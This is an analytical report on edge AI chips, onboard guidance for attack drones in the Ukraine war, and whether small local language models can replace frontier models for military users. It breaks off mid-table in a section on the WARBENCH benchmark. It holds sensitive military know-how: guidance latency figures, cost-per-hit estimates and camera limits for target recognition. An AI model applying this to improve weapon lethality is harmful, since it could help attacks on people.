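Vision models are much easier to accelerate than language models because many are small. A compact object detector may have a few million parameters, or a few megabytes at 8 bits, so a cheap chip can keep much or all of the model close to its arithmetic units. A small enough model can therefore get most of the benefit of Groq's approach at a few watts.

Chips from the Israeli company Hailo seem to help more with object detection than with text. In the Observation Post's figures, a Hailo-8L let a Raspberry Pi board process 15 times as many frames for four extra watts. Renney and colleagues tested the newer Hailo-10H on text. It ran at about a seventh of the speed that Sanyal and colleagues got from a Jetson Orin Nano Super with a slightly larger model, and used more than twice the energy per token. The two teams used different methods, but the gap is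 wide enough to suggest that the specialised chip's only advantage for text is its lower total power draw, about 5.5 watts against 16.

Blaize, a Californian firm, rates its 1600 chip at 16 trillion operations a second within 7 watts (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, *Blaize and Winmate Forge Strategic Partnership to Accelerate Edge AI Integration*). An ordinary processor often finishes one layer of a neural network and writes the results to external memory before it starts the next. Blaize's chip starts the next layer as soon as it has enough partial results, which it keeps in its own cache. Blaize says this cuts external memory reads and writes by a factor of up to 50.

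The Blaize chip's rated efficiency is unremarkable. It is rated at 16 trillion operations per second at 7 watts, or 2.3 trillion per watt, while the Jetson module is rated at 67 trillion at 25 watts, or 2.7 trillion per watt. Both are makers' peak figures, and real workloads may rank the chips differently. On paper, the Blaize chip's advantage is its lower total power draw, which matters on a small drone because every watt reduces flight time.

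Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), another option for small platforms, are chips whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture by loading a new configuration. An FPGA can take data directly from a radar or radio receiver and process it with very steady timing. A force can also install a new model without replacing the chip. However, specialists have to turn each network into a circuit layout, and the rewirable circuits usually run slower than fixed ones. Patel and Singh count FPGAs among the types already in production, and conclude that no single architecture is best for every workload.

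Among low-power chips, SAKURA-II, from the Japanese company EdgeCortix, has the most detailed public record of US military testing. In May 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave the company a prototype agreement, the first for a Japanese firm, according to Evertiq's *Japan’s EdgeCortix wins US defense innovation unit contract* (2025). EdgeCortix announced in June 2026 that it had met all the project's objectives so far. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute supported the benchmarking. NASA's electronics programme fired heavy ions at the chip in a Texas cyclotron to imitate radiation in space, and found no destructive failures. The US Air Force also flew the chip in a large exercise, inside a prototype gateway that links different forces' communications.

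Lt Col Spencer Liedl, an operational test director for the KC-135 tanker aircraft, confirmed that the SAKURA-II chip ran a "tactically relevant application" in flight. That is better evidence than a laboratory benchmark, because the chip had to work with the aircraft's power and radio systems and withstand its vibration. But EdgeCortix's announcement gives no frame rate, latency or power draw for the flight and doesn't compare the chip with a Jetson, so an outsider can't tell whether SAKURA-II did the job better than a graphics module would have.

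### The US Army's test of Groq

Before language models became popular, the US Army tested Groq's first chip on a much smaller kind of model. In June 2021 a company called Entanglement, with Groq as its partner, offered to help the Army Analytics Group, free of charge, find unusual records in network traffic that might be signs of a cyberattack. *Cybersecurity Anomaly and Outlier Detection Validation* (Stanek, 2022) reported the results for the group's research laboratory.

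One of the three methods was an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record to a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. The network learns mostly from normal traffic, so it rebuilds normal records well and odd ones badly, and a large error raises an alarm. Another method trained two competing networks, and the third used a mathematical technique for separating classes of data. The two neural methods reached about 70 million records a second, and the third reached 1.85 million. Stanek gives a starting point of 120,000 and a peak of 72 million, a 600-fold increase that the report rounds up to three orders of magnitude.

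The comparison is weak evidence about Groq's chip on its own. The benchmark of 120,000 came from the Army group's earlier work, and Stanek attributes it in one place to a single mathematical method and in another to Groq's architecture as well. The Entanglement team changed the algorithms along with the hardware, so the gain could come from either.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the data, which came from two public collections, one from 1999 and one from 2017. When 1 per cent of the records were attacks, the autoencoder missed 241 of 2,466. At 5 per cent it missed 9,466, and a standard score for how well it separated attacks from normal records, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork, fell from 1.0 to 0.77. Stanek attributed this to the network learning to rebuild attacks as well when it is trained on too many of them. The competing-networks method did better but caught only half the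 attacks at the higher rate. Stanek recommended testing all three methods on logs from a working security centre, and listed the lack of such a test as a limitation.

Even so, the Army had found a task that suited the chip, because the models were tiny, the records arrived in huge numbers, and a security centre has mains power. A patrol querying a language model would be running a much larger model, with few queries and no mains power.

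### A model built into the chip

A more extreme way to avoid the wait for memory is to build the model's weights into the circuit. The weights then need no loading or external memory, which removes the speed limit from the previous section and the energy spent on fetching them, but the chip could only ever run one model. Patel and Singh name Etched and d-Matrix as start-ups that design chips specifically for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, though those chips can still load new weights.

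The main objection to chips with fixed weights is that their models could soon be out of date. Dotterrer estimated that frontier abilities reach consumer hardware within twelve months. A chip takes many months to design and manufacture, and military testing takes longer, so a force could receive a model already worse than those free to download. Battlefield detectors go out of date even faster, because an enemy can change its camouflage or build new decoys. EdgeIR's *Latent AI, Sigma Defense and Abaco demonstrate hardware-agnostic edge AI* reports Latent AI's claim that its product lets troops update a model in the field within about five minutes. With fixed weights, the same update would require replacing the chip.

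Fixing a model in the chip makes most sense for a munition that a force makes in large numbers and uses within weeks. The chip performs one task for a short time, and an intruder could not alter the weights through a software update. Even then, the maker would need to be confident that the detector would still recognise its targets if the munition spent months in a warehouse.

New kinds of memory could provide some of the speed without locking the device to one set of weights. Ma and Patterson put ordinary low-power memory at about 17 GB/s per watt. A device that uses 10 watts for memory could read 170 GB a second, enough for about 42 tokens a second from the soldier's 4 GB model. Placing small processors inside the memory chips gives 5 to 10 times the bandwidth per watt. Ma and Patterson doubt that this works well for data-centre models, which are hard to divide into small enough pieces,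 but think it plausible for mobile devices with one user and a small model. If they are right, a field computer could generate 200 tokens a second or more.

### From demonstration to fielded equipment

The public record for these chips consists mostly of trials and sales agreements, whereas investigators have found NVIDIA's Jetson modules inside several weapons. EdgeCortix describes follow-on production only as a "potential" opportunity. Blaize's agreement with Winmate, a Taiwanese maker of rugged computers, targets about $15 million in first-year business, but the announcement does not mention any armed force as a customer. Winmate says its computers are already used on naval vessels and at border posts, but it presents Blaize's chips as an addition to future versions. Groq (2025) advertised eighth place in a ranking of national security start-ups, which measures a company's standing rather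 than the use of its equipment. Armed forces seldom publish parts lists, so some of these chips may be in use without public knowledge.

Software is one reason a buyer might stay with the graphics module. Patel and Singh estimate that graphics processors earn about 80 per cent of the revenue from AI chips, so developers usually write and test their models for these processors first. To move a model to another chip, an engineer converts its weights to a number format that the chip supports, replaces any unsupported operations, and compiles the result with the maker's tools. Blaize supplies a kit that imports models from PyTorch and TensorFlow, the usual development frameworks. The converted model still needs new accuracy tests, because rounding can change what a detector misses. The choice of software also greatly affects speed, as the sevenfold gap between two tests of one model on the same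 Jetson showed.

Latent AI tries to reduce this dependence by preparing models that run on different makers' hardware. It planned to show the approach with two defence firms at a naval trade fair in February 2026. The demonstration included only ordinary processors and graphics processors, so it didn't show that a model can move as easily to a specialised accelerator.

Qualifying a new chip also takes time. Winmate builds its computers to MIL-STD-810H, a US military standard for tests such as vibration and sudden temperature changes, and changing the chip can mean repeating some of those tests. EdgeCortix's project took 13 months from the agreement to the announcement of its results, and the chip was still a prototype component at the end. A delay that long could cancel a modest efficiency advantage, because NVIDIA will often have released a better module by then.

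A force that already owns a tested Jetson computer therefore needs a strong reason to switch to a specialised chip. On a vehicle, saving 10 or 15 watts rarely justifies the cost of new software and another round of tests. On a small drone it can, especially if the maker plans to build thousands and can spread the cost across them.

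## What does onboard AI do for drones?

An onboard computer is useful to an attack drone mainly because it can finish the attack after the pilot has lost contact. The most common attack drone in Ukraine is a small quadcopter with explosives attached. Soldiers call it a first-person-view (FPV) drone because its pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera. Ukrainian companies built more than 1.5 million of them in 2024. Radio carries the pilot's commands to the drone and the video back. If the signal fails in the last few seconds, a drone without an onboard computer usually misses.

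### Why jamming pushes computing onto the drone

A jammer transmits strong radio noise on the frequencies a drone uses, so the drone's receiver cannot pick out the pilot's commands. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, reports that Russian forces use portable jammers to protect a valuable vehicle or gun within 200 to 300 metres, and larger equipment to disrupt signals over much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers also interfere with Ukrainian drones. Hills and buildings can block the signal too, because a drone that descends behind one loses its line of sight to the radio just as it nears its target.

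A drone flying at 30 metres a second takes 7 to 10 seconds to cross the last 200 to 300 metres to its target. In that time, a truck driving at 10 metres a second (36 km/h) moves 70 to 100 metres. A drone that holds its last course can therefore hit a parked truck, but it needs onboard tracking to hit a moving one.

Jamming also blocks satellite navigation, which matters most to long-range drones. CSIS describes a strip of electronic warfare equipment about 60 km wide along the border, which a drone flying at 30 metres a second would need over half an hour to cross. Some Ukrainian long-range drones navigate by comparing the camera's view with stored satellite and terrain images. On the Lyutyi, which reportedly accounts for up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, the computer flies parts of the route and a person mostly steers the final approach. On FPV drones with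 guidance, a pilot flies most of the route and the computer steers at the end.

Guidance for the last stretch of a flight doesn't help a drone that loses contact earlier. In the summer of 2024, the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained that Russian jammers stood along the front line instead of near the targets, which made it hard to stay connected to a drone after launch. Stepanenko (2025) reports the complaint in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank.

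### Detecting, tracking and steering

Onboard AI can do several jobs, and many drones use it for only some of them. A vision model detects and classifies objects in each camera frame, for instance as trucks, tanks or people. A tracker then matches an object from one frame to the next and estimates where it is heading. The flight controller uses that estimate to correct the drone's course many times a second until impact.

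Usually the pilot detects and classifies the target on the video, marks it and hands over control, and the computer only tracks it and steers. The Ukrainian firm NORDA Dynamics uses this method, known as pixel lock, in which the software follows a patch of the picture without needing to recognise what it shows. NORDA's first modules could steer for the last 400 metres, and by summer 2025 its newer software could steer for the last 2,000, according to DroneXL (2026), a trade site that summarised a New York Times investigation by C.J. Chivers. At 30 metres a second, that means the drone can fly without a link for the last 67 seconds instead of 13.

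In a more demanding design, the software outlines possible targets and the pilot chooses among them. In a fully autonomous drone, the software also chooses the target. A tracker only has to distinguish one patch of the picture from its surroundings, but software that chooses its own targets has to distinguish an army truck from a civilian van, a real gun from an inflatable one, and a working tank from a burnt-out one.

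Ukrainian companies use small models for all these tasks. CSIS found that they train specialised models on small datasets, often starting from open-source software, because engineers can retrain these models quickly.

### How far a drone flies during a delay

The hobby board from the first section takes half a second per frame on its own and 33 milliseconds with its AI chip, according to The Observation Post. CSIS reports from its interviews that FPV pilots face a lag of two to three seconds. The table shows how far a drone flies during each delay at 30 metres a second, which is close to the top speed of 110 km/h that the maker of Russia's Lancet drone advertises (Faragasso, *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*).

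| How the drone gets its corrections | Delay | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|
| Onboard computer at 30 frames a second | 33 milliseconds | 1 m |
| Remote computer over a satellite link | 250 milliseconds | 7.5 m |
| Onboard computer at 2 frames a second | 500 milliseconds | 15 m |
| Pilot with a lagging radio link | 2 to 3 seconds | 60 to 90 m |

The satellite figure covers only the round trip, not the time that the remote computer or a person needs to respond. Even so, the satellite link is faster than the hobby board without its AI chip. Moving the computing onto the drone shortens the delay only if the onboard computer is fast enough.

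A drone flying straight at a parked truck reaches it even if the drone's picture is half a second old. The error comes from sideways movement since the last picture, such as a truck crossing the drone's path. At 10 metres a second, that truck moves about 30 centimetres in 33 milliseconds, 2.5 metres in 250 milliseconds and 5 metres in 500 milliseconds. All three distances are less than the truck's length, and a tracker can remove much of the error by assuming that the truck keeps its speed. With a lag of two to three seconds, the truck has moved 20 to 30 metres and may have turned.

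Faster processing helps a great deal up to about 30 frames a second and much less after that. Going from 30 to 60 would mean the drone flies half a metre less between corrections. A designer with computing power to spare would do better to stay at 30 and run a larger model.

### The Lancet's claimed hit rate

The Lancet, a small winged drone that a crew of two launches from a catapult, has one of the most quoted hit rates of the war, 77.7 per cent. The figure originated with LostArmour, a website that tracks losses in the war, according to www1.ru's *Lancet kamikaze drones successfully hit targets in 77% of cases* (2025). Shephard Media's *Russia reaches new monthly record for Lancet use in Ukraine* calls the website pro-Russian. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), published by the US Army War College, gives the figure as Russia's claim "by mid-2024". Its endnote cites Army Recognition's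 *Russia Launches Over 2800 Lancet Drones Targeting Ukrainian Artillery* (2025), which credits Russian media reports of 12 January 2025.

LostArmour counted 2,806 launches, which destroyed 738 targets and damaged 1,444. The hit rate counts both, but only about a quarter of launches destroyed a target. Another 417 launches had no confirmed result, which leaves 207 recorded misses, or 7 per cent of launches.

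So few misses suggest that many failures were never counted. According to Military Africa, LostArmour collects strike videos that people post online, so a Lancet that lost its signal and crashed in a field may not appear in its data. Oryx (2022), a site that documents equipment losses from photographs and video, found that people do post some misses, and even strikes on obvious decoys. But nobody outside the Russian forces knows how many failures are missing. If 1,400 failed launches had gone unposted, half as many as the count includes, the true rate would be 52 per cent. The maker, ZALA, now puts total use at more than 4,000 and also relies on open sources.

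Some recorded hits also did little harm. The British think tank RUSI described several Lancet strikes that failed to damage artillery. Its *Spiking The Guns* (2024) quotes an officer whose gun "remained alive and well" although the Russians had claimed online several times to have destroyed it.

Even an accurate figure would be weak evidence about AI, because an operator controls the Lancet and the count doesn't show which strikes used its automatic lock-on. Faragasso reports that a dismantled Lancet contained an NVIDIA Jetson module, but calls its AI abilities "purported". Stepanenko reports that the lock-on mode had glitches in late 2023 and early 2024. In a video from January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

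### Hit rates with and without guidance in Ukraine

The most widely cited comparison, a CSIS study, found that autonomous navigation in the last stretch of flight raises the success rate of a drone strike from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. If so, a unit would need an average of about seven drones to hit one target at a 15 per cent success rate, but one or two at 75 per cent.

CSIS got the figures from interviews, some of them with people who make the guidance systems, and did not run a trial. It does not report how many flights each range is based on, what the drones attacked or how heavily the enemy was jamming. A drone counts as successful if it lands within what operators call a "reasonable" radius, so it will probably hit the tank or trench, but not necessarily the part of the tank where the armour is thinnest.

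The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. Frontline operators told CSIS that missions by cheap FPV drones typically succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. By these figures, guidance would raise a typical pilot's success rate about sixfold and an expert's about twofold. It also shortens training, since soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. For an army short of people, enabling novices to outperform today's experts may be more valuable than improving the experts.

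Perennial Autonomy, founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, makes the Bumblebee, an American quadcopter. Chivers obtained a sales pamphlet that gives the drone's direct-hit rate as over 70 per cent. This agrees with CSIS's figure, but a sales pamphlet is weaker evidence than CSIS's interviews. The evidence that the drone resists jamming is better. According to DroneXL, a Russian technical centre examined a downed Bumblebee in April 2025 and concluded that it could operate "in total radio silence". A month later, a Russian volunteer group wrote that no effective countermeasure existed. Russian engineers had no reason to advertise the drone, although they may have wanted to alarm their own superiors.

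A hit does not always stop the target. In April 2025 a Russian armoured vehicle with anti-drone protection kept moving after one Bumblebee strike until a second drone immobilised it.

Perennial Autonomy has deliberately left the choice of target to a person. A source close to the company said the software identifies possible targets, "which the human operator then chooses from" (Rozouvan, 2026, *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine*). The 70 per cent rate is therefore for the operator and the software working together.

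Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Bondar, a CSIS researcher, estimated in Breaking Defense (2025) that the military wanted to raise the share to half in 2025. Breaking Defense expected this to increase killing power twelvefold, but if AI-guided drones succeeded 75 per cent of the time and the others 15 per cent, the fleet would average 45 per cent, three times the old rate.

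In June 2025, Stepanenko found that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called it "raw" and said it followed moving targets badly. A year later, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) described large-scale use of AI guidance on FPV drones from 2025 and on longer-range winged drones from 2026, when the winged drones began attacking Russian supply convoys as far as about 150 miles (240 km) from the front. One of the winged types is Perennial Autonomy's Hornet, and a source told Janes that most Ukrainian Hornet strikes used AI guidance.

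### Drones that choose their own targets

Russia has gone further in letting drones choose their targets, at least in tests. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described the V2U, a Russian strike drone then active near Sumy. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes the service's statement that the drone's main feature was the "ability to autonomously search for and select targets". Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* adds that the V2U probably navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored terrain images. The intelligence service attributes this to increasingly strong Ukrainian jamming.

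The V2U can also take commands from a pilot over a mobile phone network, so AI software found in a wreck is evidence of what the drone could do but not of how it flew that day. Stepanenko describes Russian drones, probably of this type, that reportedly needed no operator to approve the final strike. Russia was launching 30 to 50 of them a day in groups of two to six. Neither side has published a hit rate. Calibre Defence considers resistance to jamming the V2U's main strength, which would force Ukraine to shoot it down. Ukrainian troops have done so in the Donetsk region, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine’s forces shoot down Russia’s new AI-powered drone in Donetsk region*.

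The strongest evidence of drones choosing targets without a person comes from the city of Zaporizhzhia, where Ukraine says Russia has tested such drones since May 2026. On 6 July, Russian drones attacked a petrol station there, and one of them killed three people. The New York Times, relying on Ukrainian drone experts, officials and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage, reported that an experimental AI system had guided that drone entirely. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by an independent Russian news outlet, sets out their reasoning. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. It carried a Jetson computer, which Russia obtains through grey-market suppliers. The computer's contents were not encrypted, so the experts could examine the stored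 terrain images and the code.

According to these experts, a person sends the drone towards a place such as a petrol station, and the software picks the exact target on arrival, such as the propane tanks. The missing antennas and radio silence are good evidence that no pilot was steering, but they would also fit a simpler weapon that flies to a fixed point. The claim that software chose the target therefore depends on the code, which Ukrainian experts have described but outsiders have not examined. Times reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians.

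The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that the drone could not get round a building near the petrol station and exploded short of its intended target. Several other drones did not detonate. The attack is therefore evidence of autonomy but not of accuracy, and it shows that choosing the right target is of little use if the drone can't avoid obstacles on the way.

Ukraine may have done something similar earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) covers an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 without human oversight. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has said that Ukraine is testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently.

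### Pilots and cables

Most drones in the war still depend on people. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Steckler (2026) writes that many FPV drones now use some AI, but that most are "only as effective as their human pilot" and succeed because they are cheap, manoeuvrable and easy to build. Steckler also writes that every uncrewed system still needs at least one human pilot. The Zaporizhzhia drones are probably an exception, but a few experimental weapons don't change the general pattern. NORDA's total of 50,000 guidance modules is small compared with the millions of FPV drones that Ukraine makes each year.

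Fibre-optic cable weakens the case for onboard AI more seriously, because it solves the same problem without AI. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre as it flies, and the fibre carries video and commands between drone and pilot. Neither jammers nor hills can block the signal. Stepanenko found that both armies turned to fibre in 2024 and early 2025 because machine vision wasn't working well enough. Russian forces used these drones from mid-2024 to make precise strikes on armoured equipment, and Ukraine had to catch up quickly.

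The popularity of fibre suggests that lost links, rather than pilots' poor judgement, caused many of the misses. A pilot with a clear picture until impact can correct the course, choose a weak point on a tank and call off an attack on a civilian car. If the drone has onboard guidance but no link, the pilot can do none of this after lock-on. But fibre does not make up for a pilot's lack of skill, and each drone still occupies one person. The drone also has to carry the spool, which adds weight and limits its range, and the fibre can snag or break. No published trial appears to compare hit rates for fibre and AI guidance under the same conditions, so it is hard to tell how much of the claimed rise to 70 or 80 per cent fibre would also achieve.

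Fibre-optic cables and onboard AI suit different attacks. Fibre works well over short distances when trained pilots are plentiful. Most cables are too short for a winged drone hunting trucks 150 km behind the front, so it needs either a radio link that survives jamming or an onboard computer that can guide it without one.

### The gap between small and large detectors

Steckler reports that the best object detectors available for edge devices perform "roughly 30 percent worse" than their laboratory versions, but doesn't name the models or the test. The figure appears to be based on a preprint first posted in October 2025, which Steckler also cites for the claim that the kinds of detectors deployed on drones have generally plateaued on leading benchmarks.

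The widely used YOLO family of detectors has a gap of this size between its smallest and largest models. Ultralytics, which develops YOLO, publishes the models' scores on a standard set of everyday photographs. A model scores higher if it finds more of the objects, raises fewer false alarms and draws tighter boxes around what it finds. In the 2023 generation, the smallest model, YOLOv8n, scores 37.3 and the largest scores 53.9, so the smallest scores 31 per cent lower. The Observation Post's hobby board ran YOLOv8n at 30 frames a second. If Steckler's figure reflects the same kind of comparison, it measures the difference between small and large models and excludes the further loss that smoke, snow and camouflage would cause.

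The larger model needs about 30 times as much arithmetic per frame as the smallest. On the hobby board with its AI chip, it would run at about one frame a second, and the drone would fly 30 metres between corrections. The next size up from the smallest needs only a little over three times the smallest model's arithmetic. It scores 44.9, which makes up nearly half the difference in score between the smallest model and the larger one. The Jetson module from earlier sections, a modest step up in hardware, is rated about five times as fast as the hobby board's AI chip, so in theory it could run this middle model at 30 frames a second or more.

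The 30 per cent gap matters less than it might seem for a drone whose pilot has already marked the target. The computer only has to follow one object, which fills more of the picture every second, and it doesn't need a tight box or a correct label. The gap matters much more when the software searches for targets by itself, because it may overlook a camouflaged gun or attack the wrong vehicle, with no pilot to correct the mistake.

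Language models that reason about a scene are less practical. Steckler notes that on a drone they take far longer to reach a decision than a battle allows. The Jetson module generates 19 tokens a second, so even a ten-token answer would take about half a second, while the drone flew 16 metres. Processing the image would add to the delay. The Ukrainian firm X-Drone is experimenting with spoken commands, such as an order to fly in through a window, according to DroneXL. A delay of a few seconds may be acceptable when choosing a route, but not in the last moments before impact.

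### Cheap hardware or a better model?

An onboard computer can lower the cost of each hit even though it makes the drone more expensive. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells guidance modules for about $50 to $100 according to CSIS, or $300 according to Steckler. Suppose that a plain FPV drone costs $500 and hits 15 per cent of the time. Each hit then costs about $3,300. With a $300 module and a 75 per cent success rate, each hit costs about $1,070. The module would pay for itself even if it raised the rate only to 24 per cent, so it could be worth buying even if its makers greatly exaggerate its success rate.

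For an expert pilot with a 40 per cent success rate, a plain drone costs $1,250 per hit, and the $300 module has to raise the success rate to 64 per cent to break even. It therefore makes sense for an army to give modules to its average pilots first.

Improving the model on a drone that already has a module saves less than adding the module. Raising the drone's success rate from 75 to 85 per cent would cut the cost of a hit by about 12 per cent, while adding the module would cut it by 68 per cent. Software still has to reach a minimum standard. The Lancet swerved into debris despite having a capable computer on board, and the company head who spoke in 2024 blamed weak guidance algorithms for Ukraine's slow progress. By 2026 tracking software seems to have met that standard for vehicles in the open.

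The camera can also limit the distance at which a drone recognises targets. Stepanenko's manufacturer said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, while CSIS reports recognition at about 1 km on average and up to 2 km in ideal conditions. Different cameras could explain much of the disagreement. At 500 metres, a picture 640 pixels wide with a 90-degree view spans 1,000 metres, so a truck 6 metres long takes up about four pixels, too few for any model to identify reliably. A camera with three times as many pixels across would show the truck about 12 pixels long, but the computer would have up to nine times as many pixels to process.

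Better models will matter most for drones that choose their own targets. CSIS says AI can spot decoys that fool the human eye, but it also lists decoys and camouflage among the main obstacles to target recognition. US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. A larger network would help only if it had been trained on such tricks, so the improvement has to come mainly from fresh battlefield data and frequent retraining, neither of which requires a frontier model.

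In most drone attacks today, a person picks the target, and cheap hardware would improve performance more than a better model would. Putting a $300 computer and a decent camera on a drone that has neither could multiply its hits several times, while the best available detector would add a few percentage points to a drone that already has both. Drones that find and choose targets on their own would gain more from a better model, because a faster chip would speed up their choices without making them more accurate.

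## Can a small model on local hardware replace a frontier model?

A drone can track a truck with a vision model of a few million parameters, but language models are harder to shrink. The 8 GB module from the earlier sections holds a model of about 8 billion parameters, a laptop with plenty of memory holds one of 20 to 35 billion, and the largest open-weight models have more than two trillion. Two studies of how much a military user loses by choosing a small model seem at first to contradict each other. In October 2025, a company that sells military language models reported that its 20-billion-parameter model performed as well as OpenAI's GPT-5. In March 2026, university researchers reported that smaller models broke the law of war in most of the decisions they tested.

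### Doctrine questions: EdgeRunner against GPT-5

EdgeRunner AI installs language models on laptops, phones and local servers for military users. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, by continuing its training on a narrower collection of text. One language model summarised each military document. Another used the summary and a section of the document to write questions and answers, and a third approved, repaired or discarded each pair. This produced 1.6 million records.

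The company then tested its model and GPT-5 on four sets of questions. One question asks which steps a medic should take to prevent disease under a named Army manual. A separate model, trained as a grader, compared each written answer with a reference answer and marked it correct, partly correct or incorrect. EdgeRunner's model and GPT-5 each ran at three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much text a model writes to itself before it answers. The table shows how many more or fewer errors EdgeRunner's model made than GPT-5 at the same level.

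| Question set | Questions | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mainly infantry | 180 | 5% fewer (tie) | 27% fewer (tie) | 35% fewer (win) |
| Combat medic | 446 | 8% fewer (tie) | 32% more (tie) | 69% more (loss) |
| Cyber operations | 142 | 24% more (tie) | 39% more (tie) | 9% fewer (tie) |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | 5% more (loss) | 5% fewer (win) | 5% fewer (win) |

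The small model won three comparisons, lost two and tied seven. A tie means only that chance could explain the difference, which happens easily with 142 questions. To show that two models perform equally, a tester has to choose a margin in advance and show that the difference falls within it, which the paper doesn't do. With twelve comparisons, some of the wins or losses could also be due to chance. Dividing the significance threshold by twelve to correct for this leaves one win and two losses.

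FitzGerald and colleagues publish error rates only relative to GPT-5's, which doesn't show whether the models got 5 or 50 per cent of the questions wrong. Their standard errors narrow this down, because the uncertainty in a test score depends on how often the model fails. The standard errors imply that GPT-5 at medium effort fell short of full marks on roughly 40 to 45 per cent of the general questions. On the cyber set it lost at most about 4 per cent of the marks, equivalent to six questions. The small model's "39 per cent more errors" on that set therefore amounts to about two extra questions at most.

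The high error rate on general knowledge may partly reflect the questions. One sample asks how "systemic disruption" helps to defeat an enemy in a city, and the reference answer lists three mechanisms with several points under each. A knowledgeable officer could give a different list and lose marks. EdgeRunner's model had an advantage because the same process produced its training data and three of the four test sets. The company used different prompts for the tests, removed questions that overlapped with the training data, and had three Army officers vet the result. The model could still have learned the kind of answer the process tends to produce.

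Only the cyber set is free of this problem, because a former Army specialist wrote it without AI. The small model won none of its three comparisons on that set and made more errors than GPT-5 in two of them, although the set is too small to prove much. The company keeps all the questions secret for national security reasons and offers audits only to US service members and civil servants. Because the company also sells the model, an independent test would be more useful than a larger test run by the company.

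Results also depend on the model version. The company made more than 40 training runs and scored some of them on these same four sets. One alternative version made a quarter fewer errors than the final model on the medic questions, but 14 per cent more on the combat arms questions. These differences between versions were about as large as some of the differences from GPT-5.

The test measured what each model could recall, since neither had any documents to consult. In practice a user can give a model the relevant manual, and EdgeRunner's product retrieves passages from documents before answering. GPT-5 and an untuned small model would both probably make fewer mistakes about an Army manual if they could consult it. The paper doesn't report how the untuned gpt-oss-20b did on the military questions, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the 1.6 million records helped.

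The tuned model does not match GPT-5 in general ability. It scored about the same as the untuned gpt-oss-20b in 17 of 18 comparisons on general tests, which shows that the military training did little harm. But Epoch AI lists the untuned model at 62 per cent on a set of very hard science questions, against 85 per cent for GPT-5.

### Speed and cost of a laptop model

FitzGerald and colleagues measured the untuned gpt-oss-20b at 23 tokens a second on a MacBook Air, 95 on a MacBook Pro and 262 on an RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card. GPT-5 ran at 155 tokens a second through OpenAI's cloud service. They also estimated the yearly cost per user of three kinds of work at GPT-5's prices: $249 for a staff member who sends 25 messages each working day, $6,273 for giving software agents 25 research tasks a day, and $14,454 for a program that checks incoming data every minute, day and night.

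The paper counts these sums as savings because there is no per-token charge for using a laptop. It doesn't address whether the laptop could do the work in time. The table gives an estimate based on the paper's own speeds and token counts.

| Computer | One chat message | One agent task | One monitoring check, due every 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Air (M3) | 2 min 24 s | 45 min | 93 s |
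| MacBook Pro (M4 Max) | 34 s | 10 min | 22 s |
| Desktop with RTX 5090 | 11 s | 2 min 20 s | 7 s |

The MacBook Air would fall further behind with every check, and 25 agent tasks would keep it busy for more than 18 hours. Storing results between an agent's steps would shorten the agent tasks, but heat would slow all three workloads. The chat time is long because the paper assumes an average reply of 2,625 tokens, most of which the user may never read. Extra reasoning improves answers, but the user has to wait longer for it on a slow computer.

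Epoch AI put the price of an RTX 5090 at under $2,500. Ignoring electricity and the rest of the computer, the card would pay for itself in ten years for a user who only chats, in five months for one with busy agents, and in two months if used for monitoring. This comparison favours local hardware because it sets a small local model against a large cloud model. If a 20-billion-parameter model is good enough, a data centre can also run it, for much less than GPT-5 costs.

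### Planning under the law of war: WARBENCH

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models on a harder kind of task, in which the model plays the commander and writes its own plan of action instead of choosing from a list. The researchers built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removing the names and cutting large wars down to single engagements. In one scenario, modelled on the 2008 battle of N'Djamena in Chad, the model commands government forces defending a city. Scenarios contain legal problems such as human shields, or a military target next to a protected building. The researchers discarded any scenario that a model seemed to have memorised.

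Experts in military law turned the legal rules into checklists, and three language models graded the plans against them. The compliance score is the share of legal problems that a plan handled lawfully. A separate score from 0 to 1 rates the tactics on choice of targets, allocation of forces, timing, and protection of the commander's own troops.

| Models | Ran on | Complied with the law of war | Identified the legal problem | Refused to answer |
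|---|---|---|---|---|
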